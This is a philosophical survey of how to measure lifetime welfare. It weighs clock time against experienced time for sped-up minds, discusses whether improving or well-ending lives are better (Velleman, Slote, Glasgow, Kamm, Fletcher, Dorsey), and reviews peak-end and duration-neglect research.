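Kalish thinks the computational argument would be stronger if *illusionism* were true. This is the view that the private, felt quality of experience, as people usually conceive it, does not exist. In *Draft Amnesty Week Response to Mogenson on Subjective Time*, an outline for the thesis, Kalish points out that a slowed brain fires the same number of neurons and releases the same amount of each hormone. If a pain is nothing more than such events, it is harder to see what the extra clock time could add. But few hedonists are illusionists, so this point will not help most people who need a time measure.

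Step 5 is also open to doubt. Mogensen summarized his argument for the Effective Altruism Forum in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* (2024), and one reader commented that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the pauses between steps but doesn't slow the signals themselves. If nobody is conscious during the pauses, a slow copy of Simone has as much clock time filled with experience as a fast copy, and even a clock theorist should say that their lives are equally good. But if each state of the machine sustains an experience until the next state replaces it, as a screen holds a picture until it refreshes, the slow copy does have more. The reader's point also doesn't apply to Michael's pair of brains, where the signals themselves speed up.

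### What felt duration could be

Mogensen's more general reason for distrusting felt duration is that people have only a hazy idea of what it is. He thinks we should first find a good theory of what it consists in, and then ask whether what the theory describes seems to matter. He examines two theories he finds plausible.

The first explains felt duration by the speed of thought. One driver whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such reports by saying that people's thoughts speed up in an emergency, so events around them seem slow by comparison. Mogensen accepts that this may be right, but he argues that when someone is in pain, the speed of her thoughts and memories relative to outside events doesn't in itself make the pain worse. Racing thoughts may make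 her more frightened or more aware of the pain, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense.

This is convincing about car accidents, but it applies less directly to a compressed life. The driver's thoughts speed up while the rest of the world keeps its pace. When Simone's life runs faster, her pains, her thoughts and the events she perceives all speed up together, so her thoughts never race. Someone could agree that racing thoughts don't affect how bad a pain is and still hold that all of Simone's replays are equally good.

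Kalish makes a related criticism. When we imagine thinking faster, we usually imagine a busy mind, which seems unimportant. But suppose we speed up a person's thoughts one kind at a time. At some point her mind no longer seems to race, and the world seems to slow down instead. Kalish suggests that by then we have sped up the part of her mind that does the experiencing, and that we care about the speed of this part.

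The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, as a film does, and that an event feels longer when it takes up more frames. Some evidence for frames is that people sometimes see a spinning disk turn backwards under steady light, as wagon wheels seem to do in films. One could then measure a pain by counting its frames. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and that we would have no sensible way to count its frames. If we counted each waking period as one long frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

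He can think of only one general reason why the number of frames might matter. Perhaps each frame is a short burst of experience, lasting x milliseconds, and an unconscious gap of y milliseconds follows it. If the frames came faster while each burst stayed the same length, the gaps would shrink, and more of each minute would contain pain. At most, this could make a minute of pain worse by a factor of

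1 + y/x

because at that point the gaps have disappeared. If bursts and gaps are equally long, the limit is 2. To make a minute of pain a million times worse, the gaps would have to take up all but a millionth of normal waking life. Mogensen also points out that this explanation relies on clock time, since what makes the pain worse is that it fills more of each minute.

The explanation helps even less with Simone's copies. If a simulation runs a thousand times faster, its bursts and gaps both become a thousand times shorter, so experience fills the same share of each minute. A clock theorist who believed in the gaps would still have to divide the copy's total by a thousand.

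Michael St. Jules, in a comment on Mogensen's 2024 summary, raises the possibility that the frames have no duration. We would then have to count them, and twice as many frames of pain would be twice as much pain. Experienced time would then be the right measure for compressed lives, since Simone and her copies have the same number of frames. Mogensen finds the possibility interesting and compares it with other puzzles about things of size zero, such as events that have zero probability but can still happen. Nobody in the exchange offers evidence that our experience is made up of such frames.

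### The case for experienced time

Many people who favor experienced time have given little argument for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the principle that when the duration of an experience matters in itself, subjective duration counts, but they explicitly do not argue for it. They do show why the choice matters, using the case of an upload sentenced to four years in prison. At a speed factor of 1,000, the upload would serve 4,000 experienced years if the sentence is measured in clock time, but would be free in about a day and a half if it is measured in experienced time.

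Jason Schukraft, who studied the welfare of different species for the research group Rethink Priorities, argues by analogy with intensity. If two animals receive the same electric shock and one feels it more, what matters is how bad the shock feels, not how strong the current was. Schukraft asks why duration should be treated differently. Mogensen answers that the analogy confuses a stimulus with the sensation it causes. If you touch a hot stove, what matters is how long the burning sensation lasts, not how long your hand was on the stove. Caring about the sensation's duration is the proper parallel to caring about felt intensity, and we can time the sensation with an ordinary clock.

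Mogensen's answer weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that we should use clock time. Both sides agree that we should measure the sensation but disagree about how.

The disagreement affects how people compare animals. The rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady to an animal may indicate how fast that animal experiences the world. This rate is about 60 flashes a second for humans, 146 for a small bird called the pied flycatcher and 15 for the leatherback turtle. In 2020 Schukraft estimated a chance of about 70% that there are morally relevant differences between species in the speed of experience. Mogensen suggests 10–30%, though he says his numbers are not very stable. He mainly doubts that such differences matter, not that they exist.

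Kalish gives the fullest defense of experienced time. It begins with an example borrowed from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade and learn that your whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. Kalish compares three games that take the same few minutes by the clock:

- In game A your brain runs very fast, and you live through decades.
- In game B your brain runs at normal speed, and you feel on average as you did in game A.
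- In game C your brain also runs at normal speed, but you start with false memories of the decades in game A.

By clock time, all three games can have the same total welfare, yet game A seems far more important to how your life has gone. On waking, you would remember the same things after game A as after game C, so if we still think game A matters more, the memory of a long life is not the only reason.

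The comparison with game B is a weaker test of the time measure, because game A contains decades of friendships, projects and discoveries, and game B has room for very little. A clock theorist who is not a hedonist could say that game A is better because so much more happens in it. To test the time measure alone, we need a case like Lee's, in which the faster session contains only more of the same pain.

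Kalish then looks for a principle behind the intuition, and distinguishes two ways of thinking about welfare. On the *container view*, people are like buckets, and we want to know how much welfare there is in them. On the *subject view*, welfare matters because it is good for someone, so we should ask how much of it happens to that person. If a fast mind goes through more of its own activity in each second, then in a sense each second contains more of the subject. Kalish writes the total as

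∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

where E(t) is the value of the experience at clock time t and T′(t) is the rate at which the subject's own mental process advances. This is the experienced-time sum with T′ in place of the speed factor s.

Kalish reports that Mogensen responded by asking why we should identify the subject with her thoughts. If we had to choose, it might be more natural to identify her with her feelings, and then the speed of her thoughts gives us no reason to count the feelings more. Kalish largely accepts this and turns to an argument about measurement. Suppose a brain processes a certain amount of a hormone, and we slow the brain down so that it processes the same amount over a longer time. If we measured how much hormone was in use at every moment and added up the measurements, we would get a larger total for the slowed brain, even though it had processed no more hormone. Adding up welfare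 by clock time uses the same method, and Kalish asks why experience should be the one thing in the brain that we measure this way.

A clock theorist can answer that we measure many things by clock time. A lamp gives out twice as much light in two hours as in one, even if nothing about it changes. The two sides disagree about whether pain is more like the lamp's shining or the brain's processing of a hormone. Kalish lists mental states that stay the same for different lengths of time among the possible counterexamples to the account.

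### From a uniform pain to a whole life

Mogensen's counterexample involves one-second and two-second pains, which are about as simple as an experience can be. It is unclear whether it still has any force for a human life, which is full of change and memory.

Every instant of the uniform pain feels the same, so we can stretch or squeeze the pairing however we like. But in Simone's life, her first day at school feels different from her wedding, and we have to pair each with the same event in the copy's life. There are so many events, and so many small changes within each one, that we have almost no freedom left in the pairing. We can find this pairing without assuming that experienced time is the right measure, because the contents of the two lives determine it. This weakens the charge of begging the question.

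Memory rules out most of the unwelcome pairings too. Someone whose headache has lasted ten minutes usually knows that it has lasted longer than five, so her experience is distinguishable from that of someone whose headache stops after five. A defender of experienced time could therefore restrict step 3 to experiences with enough variety and memory to fix the pairing. The restricted principle applies to Simone and does not imply that a two-second uniform pain is as bad as a one-second one.

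The restriction looks arbitrary. Suppose Simone has a steady headache while she listens to a song. If the experience is replayed faster, we can use the song to match moments of the fast headache to moments of the slow one. Now suppose we remove the song, then her passing thoughts, then her memory of how the headache began, until only the steady pain is left. None of these made the headache bad. If the fast and slow headaches were equally bad while the song was playing, it is hard to believe that the slow one became many times worse when the song stopped. And if they are still equally bad when only the pain is left, the restriction's defender can no longer appeal to the matching moments to explain why, and needs another explanation.

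She does have an explanation, and it fits Mogensen's own example. His two-second pain belongs to the same mind as the one-second pain, presumably running at the same speed, so it involves twice as much brain activity. If experienced time depends on the amount of activity, as Kalish's argument about hormones suggests, then the two-second pain is twice as long in experienced time and twice as bad, which agrees with Mogensen's intuition. Clock time and experienced time give different results only if we stretch the activity of the one-second pain over two seconds by running the mind at half speed. The stretched pain is then twice as bad as the original by clock time, but equally bad by experienced time. Intuitions about this case are much weaker than about Mogensen's.

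So the counterexample defeats a principle that people use to argue for experienced time, but not experienced time itself. But the one-second pain, the two-second pain and the stretched pain all feel the same at every instant, so someone who says that the two-second pain is worse than the other two has to appeal to brain activity, which the subject doesn't feel. That is hard to reconcile with the original thought that only what a life is like from the inside should count. It also requires a way to compare amounts of activity in very different brains, which nobody has. This second problem doesn't arise for Simone's copies, which all go through the same activity, but it does for a human and a flycatcher.

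The clock theorist is in a similar position, because the subject does not feel clock time at an instant either. The clock view also implies that a patient would gain nothing by paying to have her brain slowed down during surgery. For a compressed life, where the experiences and the activity behind them are the same as in a normal one, experienced time seems the more plausible measure, although no one has yet given a good general account of what it is.

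Clock time and experienced time may both be the wrong measure. Mogensen said of the 2023 version of his paper that he had no positive argument for clock time, though he found it more plausible than it first appears. He also gave some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally and that something else explains why longer pains are worse. Lee thinks that the stream of consciousness is a series of very short experiences and that a longer stretch has no felt length of its own, only an impression of length that we form when we look back. But that impression can't be what makes a pain bad, since a doctor could not make an operation less terrible by promising that it would seem short afterwards. Lee concludes that there may be no straightforward way to say how much pleasure or pain an episode contains. If so, hedonism is not properly defined, and other theories that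 count amounts of pleasure and pain face the same problem, even for lives lived at normal speed.

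## Views on which improvement, timing or the ending matters

Most arguments for shape views start from a pair of lives that Velleman describes in *Well-Being and Time*. One goes from a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and setbacks in early adulthood to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to a string of disasters in midlife and a miserable old age. Velleman asks us to suppose that every moment in one life has a counterpart in the other at the same level of welfare, so the totals are equal. He thinks most people will still say that the life that improves is better.

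Raibley finds the same judgment in Franz Brentano, who held in 1876 that an uphill life is better than a downhill one because it improves. Russ Shafer-Landau, in a current ethics textbook, calls this thought hard to resist, but Cahn and Vitrano urge readers to reject it in *The Trajectory of a Life*.

Velleman also argues that the additive view conflicts with how people read biographies. On that view, fifteen happy years at the start of a life raise the lowest total it could end with, and fifteen wretched years lower the highest possible total. But he says nobody who has read the opening chapters of a biography thinks those chapters limit how well the subject's life might turn out. An additive theorist can reply that the limits are real but very wide. If welfare can range from −10 to 10 in each year, a child who spends fifteen years at level 5 has 75 units, and the next 65 years could still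 take her total anywhere from −575 to 725.

Hersch and Weltman (2025), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, compare a tidier pair of lives. Benjamin Button, a character in a story by F. Scott Fitzgerald, is born old and ages backwards. Suppose he gets 20 units of welfare in old age, 15 in middle age, 10 in young adulthood, 5 in childhood and 2 in infancy, in that order. "Forwards Button" has the same welfare at each stage but lives the stages in the usual order, so his welfare rises from 2 to 20. Both lives total 52, and Hersch and Weltman think they are equally good.

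Anyone who disagrees must think that the direction or timing of welfare matters. Raibley mentions that Broome also considers whether it is best for welfare to stay even, or whether only the highest peak counts. Neither idea ranks one Button's life above the other's, because reversing a life changes neither its peak nor how much its welfare varies.

### Distress at decline and the wish to improve

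An additive theorist can try to explain the appeal of the uphill life without giving up the additive view. People whose lives get worse usually notice, and losing a career or a reputation makes them unhappy and causes further trouble. Most people also want their lives to improve, so on a desire theory the uphill life gives them something they want. Dorsey accepts that both explanations may be true, but he thinks they don't fully explain the appeal.

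His test case compares O. J. Simpson with an invented woman, J. O. Nospmis. Simpson was a football star and film actor who was acquitted of murder but lost his reputation, and later went to prison for another crime. Nospmis grows up amid gang violence and goes to prison at 25 for armed robbery. After her release she coaches basketball for troubled young people, works her way up to university teams and ends her career as a popular broadcaster.

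Dorsey then adds details to rule out the easy explanations of the difference between the two lives. Simpson is wretched in prison, but the memory of better days does not add to his misery. Nospmis wanted to get out of prison, to coach well and even to redeem her mistakes, but she never had any wish about the overall direction of her life. Dorsey thinks her life still has something good about it that Simpson's lacks.

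The hedonist Fred Feldman would disagree. As Hersch and Weltman report, he argues that if people notice the direction of their lives, the total already includes the resulting pleasure or distress, and if they don't notice, it is implausible that the direction affects how well off they are. Dorsey can counter this only with his judgment about the case. Nospmis also makes up for her past, so someone could agree that her life is better but attribute this to her making up for her past rather than to the upward trend. Dorsey himself treats an upward profile as only a sign of valuable relations between events.

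### Slote on later goods and the prime of life

Michael Slote's essay *Goods and Lives* attributes the difference to timing. He compares two politicians. The first reaches high office after years without power, does great things and dies in office at a decent old age. The second reaches the same office young and also does much good, but soon loses power and never regains it. Slote thinks we naturally see the first man as more fortunate, and he takes this to suggest that a good can count for more because it comes late.

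Every life in these examples runs at normal speed, so either time measure will do. Slote's view is then a weighted sum:

W = ∫ k(t) w(t) dt

where the weight k(t) grows as the person gets older, like the weights of 1 to 5 that favored Temkin's rising life. With those weights, Forwards Button scores 202 and Backwards Button 110. The weights apply to misfortunes as well, so a disaster at seventy harms a life more than an equally bad one at twenty.

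*Well-Being and Time* points out that Slote's claim is ambiguous. He might mean that the same amount of money or fame raises a person's momentary welfare more if she gets it late in life. An additive theorist can accept this, because the difference is already included in the height of the profile. Slote disagrees with the additive theorist only if he means that equal amounts of momentary welfare add different amounts to the value of a life depending on when they occur.

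Velleman doubts that later goods count for more just because they come later. He imagines putting one of Slote's politicians behind a veil of ignorance and offering him ten successful years, either in his thirties or in his fifties. He suspects that the man would have no preference, or at most a weak and unstable one. The man would care much more if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a slow rise and the earlier one before a sudden fall. A defender of Slote might say that success in one's thirties leaves decades in which to enjoy having succeeded, and that this hides the preference for later goods. But the offer is supposed to hold welfare fixed, so the defender needs to show that people can't imagine it as described.

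Slote also holds that some stages of life matter more than others, so k(t) is highest in the prime of life, which for him is the stage of full biological development, and lower in childhood and old age. The course notes *MODULE 3* (2025) list several of his arguments. Schoolboy glories and winning at shuffleboard in old age matter relative to their own periods but count for little in a life as a whole. He also compares people to trees, which develop, mature and decay, and thinks the mature stage is the most important.

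The prime-of-life view favors Velleman's uphill life only to the extent that more of its success falls in the prime. Backwards Button runs his business in middle age just as Forwards Button does, so if the weights follow biological maturity, the two lives are equally good. Some philosophers also doubt that childhood should count for less, and Skelton, in *Children's Prudential Value*, calls the idea puzzling.

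Piper (1986), in *Review of Michael Slote's Goods and Virtues*, argues that Slote has not found a preference about time. If human abilities matured fully between the ages of two and five, as dogs' do, we might prize what people achieved at those ages instead. So we value maturity, at whatever age it comes. This argument works well against the prime-of-life view, and Slote concedes that the goals of a stage of life are only contingently related to what comes earlier or later.

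Piper argues against the idea that later goods count for more just because they come later. On Piper's account, if we judge a life from some point within it, we may simply be biased towards that time, and if we judge it from no point in time, we can't call anything earlier or later. The second claim is unconvincing, because a person's sixties come after her thirties whatever date we judge from. Someone who looks at a whole life from outside can therefore still give more weight to its later years.

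### Glasgow on gains and losses

Joshua Glasgow places the extra value in changes in welfare themselves. Suppose Dora loses someone she loves. The loss is bad for her, and so is her grief at each moment it lasts. In a passage that Dorsey quotes, Glasgow says it is also bad for her that her welfare has dropped so far. Likewise, someone whose welfare rises from level 5 on Tuesday to level 10 on Wednesday benefits from the rise itself as well as from the better Wednesday.

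Let G be the sum of all the rises in a person's welfare over her life, and L the sum of all the falls. A simple version of Glasgow's view is

W = ∫ w(t) dt + gG − lL

where g and l say how much a rise or a fall of one level is worth. Forwards Button rises by 18 levels in all and never falls, while Backwards Button falls by 18 and never rises. If g and l are both ½, and each stage counts as one unit of time, their lives are worth 61 and 43.

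When gains and losses count equally, the formula simplifies. Each level in the middle of a life is a gain on the way up and a loss on the way down, so it cancels out and only the two ends remain:

W = ∫ w(t) dt + g[w(end) − w(start)]

If losses weigh more than gains, each dip and recovery makes a life worse, so a steady life is better than a bumpy one with the same total welfare and the same welfare levels at the start and end.

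Hersch and Weltman object that missing out can be as bad as losing. Glasgow supports his view by saying that losses are regrettable and disappointing and may lead to sadness or depression. The same is true of failing to get a dream job, even if one's welfare never falls. Backwards Button loses 18 levels over his life, but Forwards Button begins 18 levels lower. Glasgow could answer that the formula's total already counts the low start, but it also counts the low finish, so he still needs a reason to count the fall a second time.

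Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, raises the different problem that we can also create an upward slope by making the beginning worse. Suppose that you are near the end of a successful life and can't remember the first half. You pay someone to look into it, and she tells you that your childhood was horrible. Fletcher thinks you had no reason to hope for this. Nor do parents have any reason to move from a nice town to an underwhelming one so that their child's life can improve later. If an upward slope were good in itself, there would be some such reason, even if other reasons outweighed it.

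As quoted by Fletcher and by Hersch and Weltman, Glasgow replies that the loss of momentary welfare probably always exceeds the benefit of the slope. He suggests that a slope's value may always be smaller than the difference in momentary value between its first and last moments. Fletcher calls this coherent but ad hoc. It would be a striking coincidence if slopes mattered but even a tiny loss of momentary welfare always mattered more.

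How odd the reply is depends on how finely we divide the life. With Button's five stages and g at ½, lowering infancy by one level loses a full unit of welfare and gains half a unit from slope, so it never improves the life, even though slope considerably affects the life's value. But suppose we measure time in years and make only a newborn's first day worse, by five levels. This loses 5/365 of a unit and gains 5g, so it improves the life if g is above 1/365. For any g above zero, a sufficiently brief bad start improves the life. A defender of Glasgow can avoid this by comparing long stretches instead of moments, such as the first twenty years with the last twenty. However, if gains and losses count equally, the view then gives the same results as a version of Slote's, with less weight on early years and more on late ones. With the numbers used for the Buttons, infancy has a weight of ½ and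 the last stage a weight of 1½.

### Kamm's reasons against decline

Frances Kamm goes further than Velleman. He thinks a good ending helps a life when it redeems earlier misfortune, but in a passage Fletcher quotes, she says that inclines are better than declines even when we hold redemption constant. Hersch and Weltman report that in a 1998 book she considers eleven possible reasons and settles on six:

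- In a declining life, each added moment contains less good than the person has had so far.
- Decline makes our efforts counterproductive.
- It is bad to decline if we don't deserve to.
- We want to move to a position at least as good as our present one.
- An upward slope heads towards the good, which is the right way to relate to value.
- Someone in decline loses what was already his.

No single formula covers all six. Whether someone's decline was undeserved, for example, depends on facts that a welfare profile leaves out. The first reason, which Hersch and Weltman find the most compelling, does have a mathematical form. Let A(t) be a person's average welfare up to time t:

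A(t) = (1/t) ∫ w(u) du, taken from 0 to t

If welfare declines over a life and stays positive, the total keeps growing but the average so far, A(t), falls. Backwards Button's average falls from 20 to 17.5, 15, 12.5 and finally 10.4, while Forwards Button's rises from 2 to the same 10.4.

Hersch and Weltman reply that rising welfare is good only because it brings more welfare. A life that declines and then recovers is better than one that keeps declining, and the extra welfare is enough to explain why. This is true, but the recovering life has a larger total, and Kamm's claim is about lives with equal totals. The averages are a stronger objection to her view. At every stage before the last, Backwards Button's average welfare so far has been higher, and at the end the two men's averages are equal. It isn't clear why the direction in which an average moves should count for more than how high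 it has been.

Kamm (2003) also suggests that decline emphasizes how vulnerable good things are within life. If a life ends at its high point, only death takes the good away. Dorsey objects that on this view even a weekend would be better for ending well if the person died on Monday. Kamm could accept that, but she would still have to explain why revealing our vulnerability makes a life worse for the person who lives it.

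### Fletcher on the end of life

The uphill life also ends better than the downhill one. Fletcher argues that this is what matters, and that welfare at the end of life contributes more to lifetime welfare than welfare at any other point. If the end lasts for a time h and carries an extra weight e, his view is

W = ∫ w(t) dt + e ∫ w(t) dt

where the first integral covers the whole life and the second covers only its last stretch, of length h. Nothing here rewards a bad beginning, because lowering welfare at any time lowers W. When Glasgow's gains and losses count equally, his formula also gives extra weight to the final level, but it subtracts for a good start as well, and the subtraction is what causes the trouble with miserable newborns.

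Fletcher also considers children with conditions that kill them very young. He thinks it is better for such a child's short life to improve than to decline. The child never reaches the prime of life and hardly has time for a life story, so Fletcher concludes that neither the prime of life nor a life story can explain the difference. His own view explains it easily, but so does the idea that later goods count for more.

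Fletcher also argues for his view directly. If you had to choose when someone you love would suffer a bout of excruciating pain, and would then forget having chosen, you would probably not choose the very end of their life, even though pain there can't do any later harm. If you had one dose of painkiller for two strangers in equal agony, and learned that one was about to die while the other was in the middle of life, Fletcher thinks this would be enough to break the tie in favor of the dying stranger. He makes the same point about dogs, which presumably have no life plans. He thinks an owner should prefer a vet whose vaccinations hurt and whose euthanasia is painless to one whose vaccinations are painless and whose euthanasia hurts. He also finds some support in art, since a bad ending can ruin a novel in a way that a bad chapter in the middle usually doesn't.

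These cases give some reason to think that the end of a life has extra weight, but they don't show that the weight is large. Fletcher thinks the end may be as short as a person's last hours of consciousness. If it lasts ten hours, each of those hours needs an extra weight of nearly 900 times that of an ordinary hour for the end to add as much as one more year at the same level. With a much smaller weight, the ending explains little of why Velleman's uphill life seems better. Velleman describes whole decades of success and misery. If we add that both people die peacefully in their sleep after equally pleasant last days, many readers will probably still prefer the uphill life.

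A large weight also causes problems. Suppose the ending adds as much as one extra year, and a woman at level 20 could die now or live on at level 2. Living on would lower the value of her life unless she lived for more than nine years, because the worse ending subtracts 18 units and each further year adds only 2. Fletcher accepts that people can sometimes have reason to give up a little more life for a better ending, as when someone would otherwise spend a few more days unresponsive, with nothing but basic sensory pleasure. That sacrifice is much easier to accept than giving up eight years of mildly good life. He could avoid the larger sacrifice by making the weight smaller, but then his view would explain even less about the original pair.

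### Pleasure machines, wine and two sporting careers

Dorsey tests whether improvement or timing matters in itself by imagining two lives that contain little besides rising or falling pleasure. Two people spend their whole lives wired to machines that stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains. One machine starts at zero and raises the pleasure a little twice a year, while the other starts high and lowers it at the same rate. Both people get the same total pleasure. Slote's preference for later goods and Glasgow's view both favor the rising life, but Dorsey can't see how the timing of such bare pleasure could matter.

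Some versions of these views imply a large difference in value between the two lives. Suppose that each life lasts 80 years, that pleasure rises steadily from 0 to 10 in one and falls steadily from 10 to 0 in the other, and that the weight on each moment grows steadily from 0 at birth to 2 at death. The unweighted total is about 400 for both lives. With the weights, the rising life is worth about 533 and the falling life about 267, so the rising life is worth twice as much.

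Fletcher's view also favors the rising life. He replies that the machine distracts us, as does the absence of anything bad in these lives. If we allow pain as well as pleasure, it seems worse to end life in pain than to begin it with the same pain. This may be right about pain, but Dorsey asked about pleasure. Extra weight on the ending should apply to both unless bad endings matter more than good ones, which Fletcher leaves open. If only bad endings carried extra weight, he could agree with Dorsey about the machines and still say that the dying stranger should get the painkiller.

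Dorsey's next pair are successful people who do well throughout their lives and drink a glass of red wine once a week. One enjoys the wine a little less every year and the other a little more, but both get the same total pleasure from it over their lives. Dorsey finds it implausible that the first person's life is worse.

Defenders of Slote can say that the wine drinker's life is worse by too little to notice. A glass of wine that raises her welfare by one level for an hour adds only about 0.006 to her average level for the week. Glasgow may have a better answer. Each glass brings a rise and then an equal fall, so if gains and losses count equally from moment to moment, the order of the glasses makes no difference. This answer fails if he compares whole years, since the wine drinker's years do get slightly worse. A harder case is someone whose enjoyment of almost everything fades from superb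 to very good, because it is less obvious that this decline makes no difference.

The last pair are real people. Jack McKeon never played above baseball's minor leagues, but he became a manager and won the World Series with the Florida Marlins in 2003, in his seventies. John Riggins, a football player, scored his most famous touchdown in a Super Bowl at 33, and after retiring he tried acting and became a sports broadcaster. Dorsey assumes that McKeon's welfare peaked much later than Riggins's. He sees this as no reason to prefer McKeon's life, because an early peak suits a football player and a late one suits a manager. Piper had made a similar point against Slote, imagining an early achiever who is an athlete and can be content with her past success while running a restaurant.

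A defender of improvement can fairly reply that real careers differ in so many ways that we could easily miss a small reason in favor of the later peak. But then the value of improvement is hard to detect in the kind of life where it is supposed to matter. Slote has a further difficulty, because his two ideas favor different men. If later goods count for more, McKeon's triumph gets extra weight, but if goods in the prime of life count for more, Riggins's touchdown does, because he was closer to his biological prime. On Fletcher's view, neither career is better because of when it peaked, and which man has the better ending depends on how they feel in their last hours.

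## Whether the preference for improving lives can be trusted

Views that favor improvement, later goods or good endings all rest on the judgment that an uphill life is better than a downhill one with the same total welfare. Philosophers have mostly tested this judgment by inventing more cases. Psychologists have asked many people to judge painful episodes, pleasant episodes and whole lives, and found habits of judgment that are hard to defend. Someone who thinks the uphill preference comes from such a habit can offer a *debunking argument*, which explains why people would make a judgment even if it were false.

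### Peaks, endings and cold water

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people read discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes by someone going through an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. Readers thought 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second series contains everything in the first plus five more minutes of discomfort.

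The ratings add up to 15 in the first series and 19 in the second, so on an additive view the second is worse. What readers said is predicted by the *peak-end rule*, on which people judge an episode by averaging its most intense moment and its last one. That average is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second. Across all the series in the experiment, the peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and length explained only another 3%. The extra weight on final moments is the *end effect*, and the tendency to ignore length is *duration neglect*.

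Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) found the same pattern when people watched short films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other, and length made no separate difference to how pleasant or unpleasant people later said the film had been. They contrast this with a rule that they think has the force of logic: adding moments of misery makes an experience worse, and adding moments of pleasure makes it better.

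The cold-water experiment tested whether people would break this rule when choosing for themselves. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water by about one degree. Most students found the extra half-minute less painful, though still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

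Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell at the end, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they misremembered the longer one as less cold at its worst. One muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". In a second run, without the ratings students had given during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt the students would have kept their hands in the water after the first minute if someone had offered them a dry towel.

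Redelmeier and Kahneman studied patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that can be painful. The patients rated their discomfort every minute, then judged the whole procedure right afterwards and again a month later. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on these judgments, which depended mainly on the worst and final moments. The doctors and nurses present also ignored length.

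*More pain or less?* (Broome 1996) discusses the moral problem this creates for doctors. Doctors who prolong the pain so that it ends more mildly cause more pain, but their patients will judge the episode less bad. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain just for a better memory, but that most patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again. It isn't obvious which preference a doctor should respect.

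### Jen's last five years

Judging a minute of cold water is very different from judging a life. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) report three studies in which people rated how desirable different lives were. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. People also rated a terrible life that ended abruptly as worse than the same life with some moderately bad years added. This is the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labor camps.

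LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, gives results for one of the invented lives, that of a very happy woman called Jen. People rated her life the same whether she died at 30 or at 60, but substantially lower when five slightly happy years were added to the end. Suppose a very happy year is worth 8 units and a slightly happy one 3. On the additive view, Jen's life totals 240 if she dies at 30, 255 with the five extra years, and 480 if she dies at 60. So people ignored a difference of 240 units and counted a gain of 15 as a loss.

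People who averaged the years would also show both effects, since mildly good years lower a high average and moderately bad years raise a very low one. But an average doesn't depend on where the extra years come, and Diener and colleagues found weaker effects when they put those years in the middle of the life. So people seem to give endings extra weight, although averaging may explain part of the result.

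Later research supports the basic pattern but makes its cause less clear. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from studies of how people look back on experiences. People's overall judgments had a correlation of 0.58 with the peak and end of the experience, which therefore account for about a third of the variation in judgments. Duration had essentially no effect. However, the average of the whole experience predicted judgments about as well, so the studies don't show that people ignore the rest of the experience.

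Some attempts to reproduce particular results have failed. Researchers who gave children and adults one or two small gifts found little sign of the peak-end rule in three experiments. Others reproduced the end effect but concluded that endings don't get extra weight just because they come last. In nine studies with 569 people, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024, *First impressions or good endings?*) found that preferences depended on when the rewards came and when people gave their opinion. If so, people may give different answers about whether they prefer good endings if they are asked a day later.

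### Slopes and endings

The peak-end rule can produce a preference for the uphill life without any preference for improvement. Forwards Button's welfare rises from 2 to 20, so his peak, his end and their average are all 20. Backwards Button has the same peak but ends at 2, so his average is 11. Someone who judged lives by this rule would strongly prefer Forwards Button's life, but would rate a life that fell from 20 to 2 and recovered to 20 at the end just as highly.

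Testing whether people care about a life's slope as well as its ending would require comparing lives that end equally well. The Jen experiments don't do this, because they change the ending instead of reversing a whole life. Alaybek and colleagues found that an experience's trend predicted people's judgments less well than its peak and end did. But Kahneman and colleagues mention other work in which the speed of an improvement or decline affected how people judged it, so trends may still matter somewhat.

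People may also confuse slopes with endings when they look back on their own lives. The economists Prati and Senik used a survey in which 11,056 Germans rated their satisfaction with life every year from 2006 to 2016. In 2016 they also picked which of nine line graphs best showed how their satisfaction had changed over the decade. The Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?* reports that their choices were generally accurate, but that those who were more satisfied in 2016 were more likely to pick a graph of steady improvement. Some of them had become more satisfied over the decade, but people who judge the slope partly by how they feel at the end will find it hard to say whether they value the slope or the ending.

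When researchers ask people directly about the order of good and bad times, the answers differ between wages and health. Most people in one experiment preferred a job whose wages rose over time to an otherwise identical job whose wages fell or stayed flat. This is odd financially, because people who get more of their money early can save it. But when health economists asked people to value lifetimes with varying states of health, most were indifferent to the order. A small group wanted the best years first, and another group wanted them last. The health results are closer to Velleman's example because they concern whole lifetimes, and they suggest that a preference for improving lives is less common than he assumes.

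Fuhrer and Cova (2022), in *What makes a life meaningful?*, found that people's judgments of a life's meaning depend on the order of its elements and whether they form a coherent whole. This is some support for the idea that people care about more than endings. But a life can be meaningful without being good for the person who lives it, and some people who prefer the uphill life may be judging its meaning instead of its welfare.

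### What the two Buttons want

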